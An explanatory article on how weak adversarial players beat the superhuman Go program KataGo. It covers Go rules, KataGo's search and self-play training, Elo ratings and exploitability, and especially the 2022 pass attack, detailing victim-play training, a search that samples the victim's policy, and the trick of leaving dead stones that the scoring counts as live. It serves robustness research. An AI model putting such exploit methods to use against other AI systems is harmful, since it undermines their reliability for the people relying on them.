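# How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

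## Go, KataGo and what a rating means

Go is a board game in which two players compete to control more of the board. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the top professionals, by four games to one. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, builds on AlphaGo's method. It is free and open-source, and it plays far better than any human professional. In 2022 researchers set out to train opponents solely to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best of these opponents, which loses to human amateurs, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

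How a weak player can beat a superhuman Go program depends on a few details of the rules, how KataGo picks its moves, and what people mean when they call one player stronger than another.

### The rules

The board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines, with 361 crossing points. Black and White take turns putting one stone of their colour on an empty point, with Black going first. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured and removed.

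Whether a stone is captured depends on its liberties, which are the empty points directly next to it along the lines. Diagonal points don't count. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, one on the edge has three and one in the corner has two. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a connected group and share their liberties, so they can only be captured together. The British Go Association's *How to Play* uses "string" for this unit and "group" for a looser cluster, but the papers on attacking KataGo mostly use "group" for the connected unit.

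A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group takes the whole group off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. Most rule sets also forbid self-capture, so a player may not place a stone that leaves their own group without liberties unless it captures enemy stones and so opens a liberty.

Under these rules, some groups are permanently safe. Suppose a black group encloses two separate empty points, which players call eyes. To capture the group, White would have to fill both, one stone at a time. The first stone in either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because Black would still have the other eye. The move is self-capture, so White can never make it. If the group has only one eye, White can capture it by filling all the outside liberties and then playing into the eye, which takes the last liberty.

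A group that has two eyes, or can always make them, is alive. A group that cannot make two eyes or escape through the enemy stones around it is dead, even while it is still on the board. Players normally leave dead groups alone, because capturing them takes moves and changes nothing. When two groups without eyes enclose each other, the players race to capture. The side with more liberties usually wins, so players have to count liberties correctly. Occasionally neither side can make the capturing move without first losing its own stones, so both groups stay on the board in what is called a seki.

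Go also has rules to stop games from repeating forever. Sometimes Black captures a single stone and White could immediately capture the capturing stone, returning the board to its earlier position. This is called a ko, and the ko rule forbids White to recapture until White has played at least one move elsewhere. Longer cycles are also possible, so many rule sets add a superko rule. The positional version forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the game.

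A player with nothing left to gain passes, and two passes in a row end the game. The games against KataGo use area scoring, which gives each player one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection that only their stones surround. Japanese rules instead count surrounded territory plus prisoners, as the British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* explains.

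The treatment of dead stones at the end of a game matters a great deal for what follows. Human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they play on until the disagreement is resolved. Programs playing each other usually follow the Tromp-Taylor rules, a short formal rule set from 1996 that counts every stone still on the board after the second consecutive pass as live. If the game ends with one hopeless white stone inside Black's large corner, the empty points around that stone touch both colours and count for neither player. To score those points, Black has to capture the stone before the game ends.

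Wang and colleagues used a slightly more lenient version of these rules, the one KataGo trained on most often. It automatically removes enemy stones, but only inside "pass-alive" areas. In KataGo's published rules, a group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited consecutive moves. This test is far stricter than the informal judgment a human makes in deciding that a corner belongs to Black.

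Black's first move is worth about seven points, so White receives compensation, called komi. Wang and colleagues set komi at 6.5 points, and the half point rules out draws. If every point on the board belongs to one of the players, Black needs 184 of the 361 to win.

When two players are unequal, the weaker takes Black and places up to nine handicap stones on the board before White's first move. Nine stones is an enormous head start at any level. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu, for a complete beginner, down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan, the usual top. One amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the games. Professionals have their own dan ranks from 1 to 9, which are much closer together, with only two or three stones between the lowest and the highest.

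### How KataGo chooses a move

A computer could in principle solve Go by following every possible line of play to its end, but there are too many to follow. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, counts around 150 moves in a game with around 250 choices at each, which makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions, compared with an estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Like AlphaGo before it, KataGo combines a trained neural network with a limited search. The network takes in a board position and produces two main outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which estimates how likely the move is to be good. The value estimates the chance of winning from the position. The two outputs share most of the network and split only near the end, into parts called the policy head and the value head.

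*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) lists 18 yes-or-no facts that KataGo's 2019 network receives about each point. They include the colour of any stone there, whether its group has one, two or three liberties, whether ko forbids a move there, and whether an unbroken series of ataris (a "ladder") would capture the stone. Separate inputs give the komi and the rules. No input shows which stones form a group, or how many liberties a group has if it has four or more, so the network has to derive both from the stones.

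It does so with layers of convolution, a technique from image recognition. Most layers combine each point with its eight immediate neighbours, so information about a distant stone must pass through many layers. Wu added a shortcut called global pooling at several places in the network. It feeds averages and maxima over the whole board back to every point.

On top of the network sits Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, KataGo builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible continuations. The tree grows by one position at a time, in a step called a playout:

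1. Start at the root and pick one of the candidate moves with a selection formula.
2. From the resulting position pick a reply for the opponent with the same formula, now favouring what is good for the opponent. Continue down the tree in this way until the path reaches a position that is not yet in it.
3. Add that position to the tree and run the network on it, which gives a value and a fresh set of move probabilities.
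4. Go back up the path and work the new value into the running average of every position along it.

The next playout starts from the root again, with slightly different averages. Wu's selection formula, written here in simpler notation, gives every candidate move $m$ a score, and the search follows the move with the highest one:

$$\text{score}(m) = Q(m) + k \cdot p(m) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{n_{\text{all}}}}{1 + n(m)}$$

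- $Q(m)$ is the average value of all the positions that the search has examined so far after $m$, from the point of view of the player choosing.
- $p(m)$ is the policy's probability for $m$.
- $n(m)$ is the number of playouts that have already gone through $m$, and $n_{\text{all}}$ is the total of these numbers over all the candidate moves from the same position.
- $k$ is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. Wu used 1.1.

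The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves with a high policy probability and few playouts, and it shrinks as a move gets more playouts.

In an invented example where values are plain winning chances, the search has done 100 playouts. Move A has had 80 of them, with an average value of 0.52 and a policy probability of 0.70. Move B has had 20, with an average value of 0.50 and a policy probability of 0.25. The formula gives A about 0.615 and B about 0.631, so the next playout goes to B, although A has the higher average value.

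Suppose the policy gives move C a probability of one in a thousand, and the search has never tried it. An untried move has no average, so KataGo uses the average of the position before the move, minus a penalty. With Wu's constants, C scores about 0.33. If the other averages stayed the same, the search would need some 33,000 playouts before it tried C for the first time. Search can correct the policy's mistakes, but it relies on the policy to guide which moves it tries.

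When the search stops, KataGo generally plays the move with the most playouts. The standard measure of search is the number of visits, meaning positions examined per move. At one visit, KataGo does not search and plays straight from the policy.

KataGo uses the same network to generate both its own moves and its opponent's in the search tree. This amounts to assuming that the opponent evaluates positions exactly as KataGo does, which is correct when KataGo plays a copy of itself.

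### Learning by self-play

KataGo learned from games it played against itself, not from human games. It started with a network that played at random and chose moves in these games using the search just described. For each recorded position, training pushed the policy towards the search's distribution of playouts and the value towards the actual result of the game. A search guided by the network usually picks better moves than the network alone, so imitating the search improves the network. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

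Much of Wu's paper is about reducing the computation this cycle needs. Each game produces only a single win or loss, so the value needs many games, while the policy needs careful searches to imitate. As a compromise, Wu ran a full search on only a quarter of the turns, at first 600 positions and later 1,000. The other turns got a quick search of 100 positions, later 200, and were left out of the training data. Wu also had the network predict who would own each point at the end of the game. If a player loses by misjudging one corner, the ownership prediction can help identify that corner, which the result alone can't do.

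A program that only plays itself needs a source of variety, so Wu varied the komi, the rules and sometimes the board size from game to game. In the full searches, Wu also replaced a quarter of the policy's probability at the root with random noise, so that the search would sometimes try moves to which the policy gave little probability.

The main training run in the 2019 paper took 19 days on at most 28 of Nvidia's V100 chips and produced 4.2 million games. The resulting network won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's re-creation of DeepMind's later self-play programs, with both sides using 1,600 playouts per move. Wu estimated that KataGo reached this strength with about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation. Volunteers later took over the training, contributing games from their own machines. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's strongest reliably rated network at the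 time of the first attacks in 2022 had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 chip) and about 57 million games to train.

In July 2026 the KataGo project released version 1.17.0, the first official version to support transformers, the type of network behind large language models. KataGo's transformer networks are stronger and more efficient than all of its earlier networks.

### Elo ratings and KataGo's strength

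Kyu and dan ranks are too coarse for programs, so researchers use Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. Every player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, the probability that A wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

In games with draws, $P$ is an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%, and each 400 points of advantage multiplies the odds by ten. Only rating differences matter, and they are meaningful only among players connected by game results, so a 2,700 on one organisation's list may not represent the same strength as a 2,700 on another's.

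When Wang and colleagues did their work, the top human on goratings.org, a worldwide list of professionals, was rated 3,845. They put the 2022 KataGo network at about 4,500 when it searches 512 visits per move. Under the formula, that 655-point gap gives KataGo a 97.7% chance of winning each game. They put the same network at about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. With eight visits it reaches about 3,063, good enough for the world's top 500, and beyond 128 visits they count it as superhuman. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) set that threshold at 64 visits for the networks they studied, and either number is a very small search for a modern computer.

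These figures don't come from matches between the 2022 network and leading professionals. Wang and colleagues worked them out through a chain of other programs:

- The chain starts from an early version of ELF OpenGo, which at 80,000 visits had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which put it at 4,245 or more.
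- ELF's final version was about 150 points stronger, and the best network of the 2019 KataGo paper was at least its equal. That gives the 2019 network about 4,395 at 80,000 visits.
- Cutting the 2019 network's search from 80,000 visits to 1,600 costs it about 834 points.
- The 2022 network without search won only 27 of 3,200 games against the 2019 network at 1,600 visits, which puts it another 823 points down, at 2,738.

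The first step is the least certain. Winning twenty games out of twenty shows, at 95% confidence, only that the winning rate is at least 83%. The four professionals ranked third, fifth, 23rd and 30th in the world. Using 83% instead of 90% would lower every figure in the chain by roughly 120 points, but KataGo at 512 visits would still be more than 500 points above the top human.

The effect of extra search is also uncertain, because that part of the estimate rests on games that KataGo networks played against each other. The KataGo training site carries a warning that ratings from such games might be mildly inflated. The estimate for play without search, however, has some outside support. On the online server KGS, a slightly older network with no search ranked at around the level of a top-100 European player. This evidence is rough, because people play less seriously there than in tournaments.

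The whole chain also assumes that results are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Ranking players from weakest to strongest only makes sense if this mostly holds. In rock-paper-scissors, it doesn't, because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. Results that form a loop like this are non-transitive, and a single number per player cannot describe them. If three players each always made a different throw and played each other equally often, they would all end up with the same Elo rating. The formula would then predict an even contest for every pairing, even though the same player would win every time.

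## What was expected of Go programs before November 2022

An Elo rating summarises a player's results against the opponents it has met, so it gives no information about the opponent best suited to beating that player if the two have never played. Before Wang and colleagues published their first attack on KataGo in November 2022, there were good reasons to think that only an extremely strong Go player could beat the program regularly, though there were also some signs to the contrary.

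### Exploitability

Suppose an opponent has unlimited time to study a player whose strategy never changes. Game theorists call the most successful strategy against that player the best response. The player's exploitability is how much more the best response gains against it than an opponent could gain against perfect play.

To put a number on this, score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and let the two sides take Black equally often, so that any advantage of one colour cancels out. A perfect player then averages at least 0 against anybody. For a player $\pi$, the exploitability is

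$$E(\pi) = \max_b\,(2w_b - 1)$$

where $w_b$ is the share of games that opponent $b$ wins against $\pi$, and the maximum runs over every possible opponent. It is 0 for a perfect player and 1 for a player that some opponent beats every time.

Finding that maximum exactly can mean going through the whole game tree. Researchers did this in 2011 for a two-player form of Texas hold'em poker with about 10^14 decision points (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022, *Approximate Exploitability*). Go has roughly 10^170, which is far too many. Researchers can instead train an opponent and count its wins. If the opponent wins 90% of its games, the exploitability is at least 0.8, and it may be higher because a better opponent may exist. A failed attack proves very little, because the program might be close to perfect or the attackers might have missed a weakness.

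### The case for self-play

Much of the confidence in Go programs came from the way they learn. A rock-paper-scissors player that trains only against its own latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, without improving. In 1951 George Brown described fictitious play, in which the player finds the best response to the average of all its opponent's past moves. The player still cycles through rock, paper and scissors, but the average settles at one third each, and no opponent can expect to win more often than it loses against that mixture.

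The averages also provably converge in any other finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. They converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by deviating. A player who follows its half of the equilibrium has an exploitability of zero. Wang and colleagues cite Brown's work and a 2015 paper by Johannes Heinrich and others as support for the hope that self-play would make Go programs robust.

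KataGo's training is only loosely related to this procedure. It never computes a best response, and the opponent in its search is the current network rather than an average of all earlier ones. No one has proved that this training leads to unexploitable play.

Another, more practical argument was that if a program has a weakness its own search can find, it will lose games against itself because of it, and training will correct the mistake. David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, gave an example in an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*. AlphaGo had what Silver called "delusions", persistent errors in judging certain positions. The team collected 100 of these positions. AlphaZero, a successor that learned entirely from self-play, eventually judged all 100 correctly without any special training on them. When the team restarted training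 from new random networks, the errors disappeared in roughly the same order each time.

This is decent evidence that self-play repairs the kinds of mistakes that come up in strong play. But all 100 positions were errors the team already knew about. If a weakness never comes up during self-play, it causes no losses, so training provides no pressure to remove it.

### The spinning top

Self-play needs much less help in a transitive game. The program only has to keep beating its latest version, because whatever beats that version also beats everything weaker. Go as a whole isn't transitive, but Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that it becomes closer to transitive as players get stronger.

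In their picture, all possible ways of playing a game fill the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for general strength, and width for how many players at that height beat each other in loops. The middle is wide because players of moderate skill have many different styles, and each style does well against some and badly against others. The shape narrows towards the upper end because very strong players have few weaknesses that an opponent could exploit with a particular style. It also narrows at the bottom, where players are trying to lose.

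Czarnecki and colleagues measure the width by sorting players into groups called Nash clusters. They start with a table of results between all the players and find a mixture of players that nobody in the table can beat on average. The players in that mixture form the top cluster. The researchers then remove those players and repeat this with the rest until nobody is left. In a perfectly transitive game, every cluster contains one player, whereas rock, paper and scissors all belong to the same cluster.

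They also prove that a higher cluster, using its best mixture, at least breaks even against any lower one, but an individual player in a higher cluster can still lose to an individual in a lower one.

Their evidence on Go comes in two parts. One is a proof that the full 19 by 19 game contains loops of at least 2^1000 players. It relies on a strange set of players who use their stones to send messages:

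1. Each player gets half the board, 180 points, and one point in the middle stays empty.
2. Each fills its own half in an order that encodes its identity. There are enough possible orders to carry about 1,000 bits of information.
3. Once both halves are full, each player has worked out who the other one is. A table fixed in advance dictates who should win.
4. If Black is supposed to lose, it resigns. If Black is supposed to win, it plays the middle point.

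The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a gigantic loop. Nobody would play like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues place these players in the thick middle of the spinning top. The proof shows that Go has enormous loops somewhere, but not that they thin out near the tip. The paper states that the shape itself needs separate evidence.

That evidence comes from experiments, which for Go used 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards. The researchers generated 2,000 simple players for each game. Most looked a fixed number of moves ahead, from zero to nine, and some of these were trying to lose. The others ran a Monte Carlo tree search with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations. After duplicates were removed, about 1,000 players per game remained on average, and the researchers computed the clusters from these players' results against each other. On the 3 by 3 board, the clusters were largest among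 players of middling strength and smaller among weaker and stronger ones, but even the strongest players formed clusters of more than one.

The Go experiments were very different from games against KataGo. They used a nine-point board, which is too small for most of what decides a real game of Go. None of the players used a neural network or had trained to beat one particular opponent. If weak specialists that beat strong programs exist, this sample was unlikely to include one.

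Evidence from other games does support the general shape. Czarnecki and colleagues found it in Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and among 900 versions of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Later, *JiangJun* (2023) reported it for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using more than 10,000 games from an online platform. Loops were also most common in the middle of the rating range there.

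According to the theory, a Go program with a good network and a search starts its training fairly high up the spinning top, where there are fewer loops to get stuck in. Simple self-play might then be enough, and results involving something as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. But Czarnecki and colleagues warned that if a learning algorithm only has to beat a given set of opponents, it may find a very weak strategy that does so. They pointed to tricks that people had found against OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and to the "exploiters" that DeepMind trained against AlphaStar. They suggested that such loops could be a much bigger problem for algorithms than for people.

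### Weaknesses that Go players already knew about

AlphaGo lost only the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Lee, playing White, wedged a stone into the middle of Black's position at move 78, and AlphaGo answered badly and eventually resigned. Lee was one of the best players in the world and won with a brilliant move, then lost the next game, so his win gave nobody a reliable method for beating the program.

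The Go community knew about other, more systematic weaknesses before the attacks. Wang and colleagues describe several, drawing largely on conversations with David Wu.

Ladders, or unbroken series of ataris, are the most basic. Each side has only one useful move at a time, and the same situation repeats one step further along the diagonal. This can go on for dozens of moves, until the stones reach the edge of the board and are captured or connect to a friendly stone and escape. Beginners learn to read ladders early because there are no choices to consider, but Go programs often get them wrong, even with thousands of playouts per move. The outcome depends on stones at the far side of the board, and a mistake can decide the game. Wu addressed this by giving KataGo information about ladders as an input, computed by hand-written code.

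Programs also occasionally failed to detect that a group was one move away from capture. The known cases involved very large groups in slightly unusual situations, which an intermediate human player would have judged correctly. KataGo had a hand-written aid for this problem too, since its inputs included liberty counts.

Programs also had trouble in the opening with Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, an extremely complicated sequence in which a player has to find several unusual moves to avoid falling behind. KataGo's developers added many of its variations to the program's training, but some other programs continued to play parts of it poorly.

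In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. Wang and colleagues mention no special fix for this strategy. It wins only occasionally, because the program has most of the game to find, by chance, a good move that also breaks the symmetry.

Each of these repairs began when a person noticed the problem. Self-play alone hadn't removed the ladder problem, although ladders are among the most common patterns in Go.

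Michael Dennis, a co-author of the KataGo attack, built a position by hand that exposed another kind of failure. Black has several columns of stones that are not yet connected, and a large white group sits on the right. If Black joins up all the columns, the white group is surrounded and Black can capture it and win. Each gap between neighbouring columns has two empty points, and a black stone on either one closes the gap. Black's winning strategy is simple:

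- If White plays in a gap, Black plays the other point in the same gap.
- If White plays anywhere else, Black closes any gap that is still open.

Yet when KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because Black must follow the strategy for many moves without a mistake. The position looks nothing like a real game, and a sensible opponent would never let it arise. But it showed that a superhuman program could fail at something a person finds trivial, and it helped inspire the project to attack KataGo.

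### Attacks on other programs

The method later adapted against KataGo came from research on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took players that other researchers had trained by self-play in two-player physical contests. They froze each player, called the victim, and trained a new opponent, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could affect what the victim observed only by moving its own body.

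In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker and cross a finish line. The adversary, playing the blocker, fell to the ground in a contorted position instead of standing, and the runner tended to fall over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of its games this way, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversary had trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as its victims.

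To find out why the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a constant, typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary but did worse than before against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of the time. So the adversary was winning through what the runner saw, and the results were clearly non-transitive. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of their games, so strange behavior alone didn't explain the adversary's success.

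In humanoid sumo, where a player who falls over loses, the attack did well against one victim but worse than normal opponents did against two others. It did poorly against four-legged robots.

Gleave and colleagues also trained the runner further against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when they repeated the attack on the improved runner, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, this time by lying down and tripping the runner.

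One could reasonably doubt that any of this would carry over to Go. The robots were far from superhuman, and a small error while running was enough to make them fall. They also acted without search, which Go programs normally use.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, attacked Go programs by adding one or two "meaningless" stones to positions from recorded games, usually deep inside territory that already belonged to one side. A stone counted as meaningless if it hardly changed KataGo's estimate of the winning chances with 800 playouts. They looked for altered positions in which the program under test made a blunder or badly misjudged who was winning.

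With 50 playouts per move, KataGo chose a losing move in at least one altered position in 68% of the 19 games tested, and badly misjudged at least one such position in 58%. At 25 playouts the figures were 100% and 89%. These are percentages of games, not positions, and each game offered a huge number of alterations to try. Fifty playouts is a little below the level at which researchers call KataGo superhuman, and KataGo made these errors in fewer games as the number of playouts increased.

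Three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, checked 100 of the examples. For 90% of them, they could quickly confirm that the added stones were pointless. They recognised all the blunders the program made without search, but only 70% of those it made with search.

Wang and colleagues object that these positions would not arise in play. KataGo's network also receives the most recent moves, so the added stones make it look as though KataGo has just played a pointless move. An attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves could simply make the opponent resign.

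Some of Lan and colleagues' results support part of this objection. They noticed that the programs relied heavily on the last move played. When they averaged the network's policy over two different orders of the recent moves, the success rate of the two-stone attack on KataGo without search fell from 100% to 89%, and that of the one-stone attack fell from 84% to 58%. Some of the blunders therefore came from the odd move history rather than the stones themselves, but many remained. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no systematic way to steer a program into these positions.

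Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that had to win real games of Go from the start. Like Gleave and colleagues, they froze the victim, which turns a two-player game into a learning problem for one player. Their opponent also searched ahead, using the victim's own policy to predict its replies. They tested the method on simple players for which they could work out the exact best response to them, and it usually came close.

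Their target in Go was a replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the trained opponent won 90% of its games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. If the colours were evenly split, the replica's exploitability was at least 0.8 without search and at least 0.3 with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica at 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and possibly superhuman. The replica was proprietary, so outsiders couldn't play against it to look for the weakness themselves, as they could with KataGo.

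## The first attack: training an opponent to make KataGo pass, 2022

Anyone can download KataGo, give its network a position and see which moves it rates highest. The first successful attack on the program needed little more than that. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) described an opponent that won 999 of 1,000 games against KataGo's 2022 network playing without search. The opponent won by getting KataGo to pass when ending the game meant losing it. A later version of the paper, published in 2023 under a different title, reports 1,047 wins in 1,048 games, or 99.9%.

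### What the attacker can do

During a game, the adversary has no special powers. It can place a stone or pass, like any other player.

Outside the game, the attacker has what Wang and colleagues call grey-box access to the victim. It can feed any position into the victim's network and read the output, but it can't see the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. KataGo's weights are public, so the researchers imposed this limit on themselves. Because the attack doesn't need the weights, it could work on any program the attacker can run, including a commercial one whose weights are secret. The victim stays fixed, so it can't learn from its losses.

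The researchers judged the attack by how often the adversary won and how much training it needed. The amount of training mattered because anyone with enough computers could train KataGo for longer until it beat its older self, which would only produce a stronger Go player. The researchers also wanted to see a loop, in which the adversary beats the victim but loses to a third player that the victim beats. This would suggest that the adversary was exploiting a specific weakness rather than simply playing better Go.

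### Victim-play and the adversary's search

The adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, a procedure that Wang and colleagues call victim-play. It trained only on positions where it was to move, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Otherwise, its training was close to KataGo's own. The adversary had a policy and a value, searched with 600 visits before each move, and learned from the results of the search and the game.

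The search itself needed a bigger change. If the adversary used its own network to predict its opponent's replies, as KataGo does, it would be planning for an opponent that plays like the adversary, and it would miss the mistakes that only KataGo makes. The researchers therefore put both networks into one search tree:

1. On the adversary's turns, the search picks a move with KataGo's usual selection formula and the adversary's own network.
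2. On the victim's turns, it runs the victim's network and draws one reply at random, using the victim's move probabilities.
3. The path continues until it reaches a new position or the end of a game. For a finished game, the search uses the actual result under the rules instead of an estimate.
4. The search updates its averages along the path. They include finished games and positions where the adversary is to move, but leave out the other positions where the victim is to move.

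If the victim's network gives a terrible move a probability of 90%, about nine in ten of the search's visits to that position will follow that move. A trap's estimated value therefore reflects how well it works against the victim. An ordinary search would concentrate on the victim's best reply, so a trap that works only if the victim misses that reply would look worthless.

This sampling variant perfectly models a victim that plays without search. It underestimates a victim that does search, because the search will catch some of the mistakes in the victim's policy. A refined version averages the victim's predictions over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does by default.

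The recursive variant deals with this by running the victim's whole search at every position in the tree where the victim is to move, which takes much more computation. Suppose the adversary uses 200 visits against a victim that uses 64. The victim is to move in about 100 of the positions in the adversary's tree, and each of these needs 64 runs of the victim's network. The other 100 need one run each, so a move takes about 6,500 network runs, compared with 200 for the sampling variant. The researchers trained the adversary with the sampling variant and used the recursive one only in some of the test games.

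Wang and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is a major conceptual breakthrough. Timbers and colleagues had already used the victim's policy inside an attacker's search. The recursive variant was new, and so was the way the adversary trained against progressively stronger opponents.

### A small network and a ladder of victims

The adversary's network has six blocks of layers, with 96 channels (separate grids of numbers covering the board) in each. The 2022 KataGo network has 40 blocks with 256 channels each, so it needs about 50 times as much computation to evaluate a position.

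The small network started with random weights, because starting from a copy of KataGo would have broken the rule against reading the victim's weights. Wang and colleagues also thought a random start would make the adversary more likely to find weaknesses and less likely to become a stronger ordinary player.

A random player loses almost every game against KataGo. If every game ends in a loss, the results don't show which moves were better. Extra training targets such as KataGo's ownership prediction help somewhat, because the adversary can learn from them even in games it loses.

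The main solution was a curriculum, in which the adversary trained against a series of increasingly strong victims. The KataGo project publishes networks from its whole training history, so the researchers could start with one from about a quarter of the way through. Whenever the adversary was winning more than half its games, they switched to a later network. They used six victims, all playing without search, and the last was the 2022 network.

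The whole process took about 92,000 games and 20.4 GPU-days, at most 0.13% of the computation that went into training the 2022 network itself.

The adversary became very specialised as it trained. As it improved against the 2022 network, its win rate against the early network, its first victim, fell to about 22%, although the early network is the weaker Go player. A separate adversary trained against the early network did better against that network than against the 2022 one. If the adversaries had just been getting better at Go, both should have won more often against the weaker network.

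### How the pass attack works

The adversary claims one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board. It then places some weak stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, and a human would call them dead. But KataGo passes without capturing them. The adversary passes too, which ends the game.

The scoring removes dead stones only inside pass-alive areas, and KataGo's area is not yet pass-alive. The adversary's weak stones there therefore count as live, and the empty points around them count for neither player because they border both colours. The adversary's corner contains no enemy stones, so all of it counts for the adversary.

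An invented example, chosen to roughly match the average scores in the experiment, shows how large the effect is. Suppose the adversary's corner covers 113 points, including 27 of its own stones. The rest of the board contains 46 KataGo stones, 19 weak adversary stones and 183 empty points. Leaving out komi, the two ways of counting give:

| How the 19 weak stones count | Adversary | KataGo | Result |
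|---|---|---|---|
| Dead, as a human would judge | 113 | 248 | KataGo wins by 135 |
| Live, under the rules in force | 132 | 46 | Adversary wins by 86 |

KataGo's network behaved as if the first row applied. Wang and colleagues examined 250 games in which it played without search. It passed and lost in 247, and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its last move before the end, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, although it was one move from losing by an average of 86.

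The position isn't inherently hard for a neural network to judge. The adversary's much smaller network put its own winning chances at 98.6% on average, when the true figure was 98.8%. Its predictions were typically off by less than two points, while the victim's were off by more than 200. Wang and colleagues suspect that the victim misjudges these games because they look nothing like the ones it played against itself. That seems likely, because the adversary learned to judge the same positions with very little training on them.

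They also tested several simple hand-written programs, which pass whenever KataGo has passed and a second pass would win. The best of them plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can. It won 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network without search. The early network that served as the first victim, also without search, lost every game to both this program and one that played completely at random.

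So almost anyone could have found part of the weakness. But the crude programs mostly won because of komi and hardly ever won as Black, whereas the trained adversary wins with both colours, often by more than 50 points.

One of the researchers, a player weaker than 20 kyu, tried to copy the adversary's style by hand but could not beat KataGo at the paper's settings, so the adversary may be doing something subtler than is apparent from its games. The same researcher did beat a KataGo program on the KGS server that had the "friendlyPassOk" option on, which makes KataGo more likely to pass.

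The adversary is not a good player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, beat it in two games, by 314.5 and 253.5 points. FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the authors worked, lists both games in its *Human games*.

### A little search defeats it

Without search, KataGo never examines what happens after it passes. A search can look ahead to the opponent also passing, which ends the game. The search then gets the true result, a loss, and this makes KataGo more likely to choose another move.

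KataGo needs only a little search to stop the attack. In the 2023 version of the paper, the adversary with the sampling variant won all 160 of its games against the 2022 network without search, but only 15.3% when the network used eight visits. Giving the adversary more visits did not help. With the recursive variant, the adversary won 87.8% of games when the network used eight visits but only 8% at 16, and by 32 the attack no longer worked.

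The first version had reported far better results for the attack. In that version, the sampling variant won 80% of games against KataGo with 32 visits. When the adversary used 4,096 visits, it still won 54% against KataGo with 64 visits, a setting that Wang and colleagues then considered comparable to the best human players.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, tried to reproduce these numbers, according to a second-hand report in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He confirmed that the network alone was vulnerable, but found that even a tiny amount of search stopped the losing passes. The person reporting this had the impression that Wu thought a bug in KataGo's code for playing matches was quite a plausible explanation.

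The later figures are much closer to what Wu found and are more reliable. Eight visits is well below the superhuman threshold, so the pass attack beat a program of professional strength but never a superhuman one.

### Did KataGo really lose?

Many Go players thought KataGo had won these games, because under human rules the scattered stones would count as dead and KataGo would win easily. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who had played Go since childhood, compared the result to beating KataGo after declaring that five stones in a row wins.

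On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, FAR AI partly agrees. It says KataGo's prediction of a win is "in a way" right, because capturing most of the adversary's stones would have been simple.

A more serious version of the objection was that the researchers had scored the games under different rules from the ones KataGo learned. Critics pointed to Wu's 2019 paper, according to which players in KataGo's practice games did not have to capture enemy stones inside pass-alive territory. If that exception had covered the scattered stones, KataGo would have had no reason to capture them, and passing would have been correct.

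But the exception does not cover them, because KataGo's territory in these games is not pass-alive. The researchers used the same exception when they scored the games, and it made no difference. One critic in the discussion looked up the definition of pass-alive and withdrew the objection. One of the researchers added that KataGo's network receives the rules as an input, and that KataGo would not have won the published examples under any version of area scoring it had ever supported. The option that makes KataGo pass early to suit human opponents was also off in all the training and test games.

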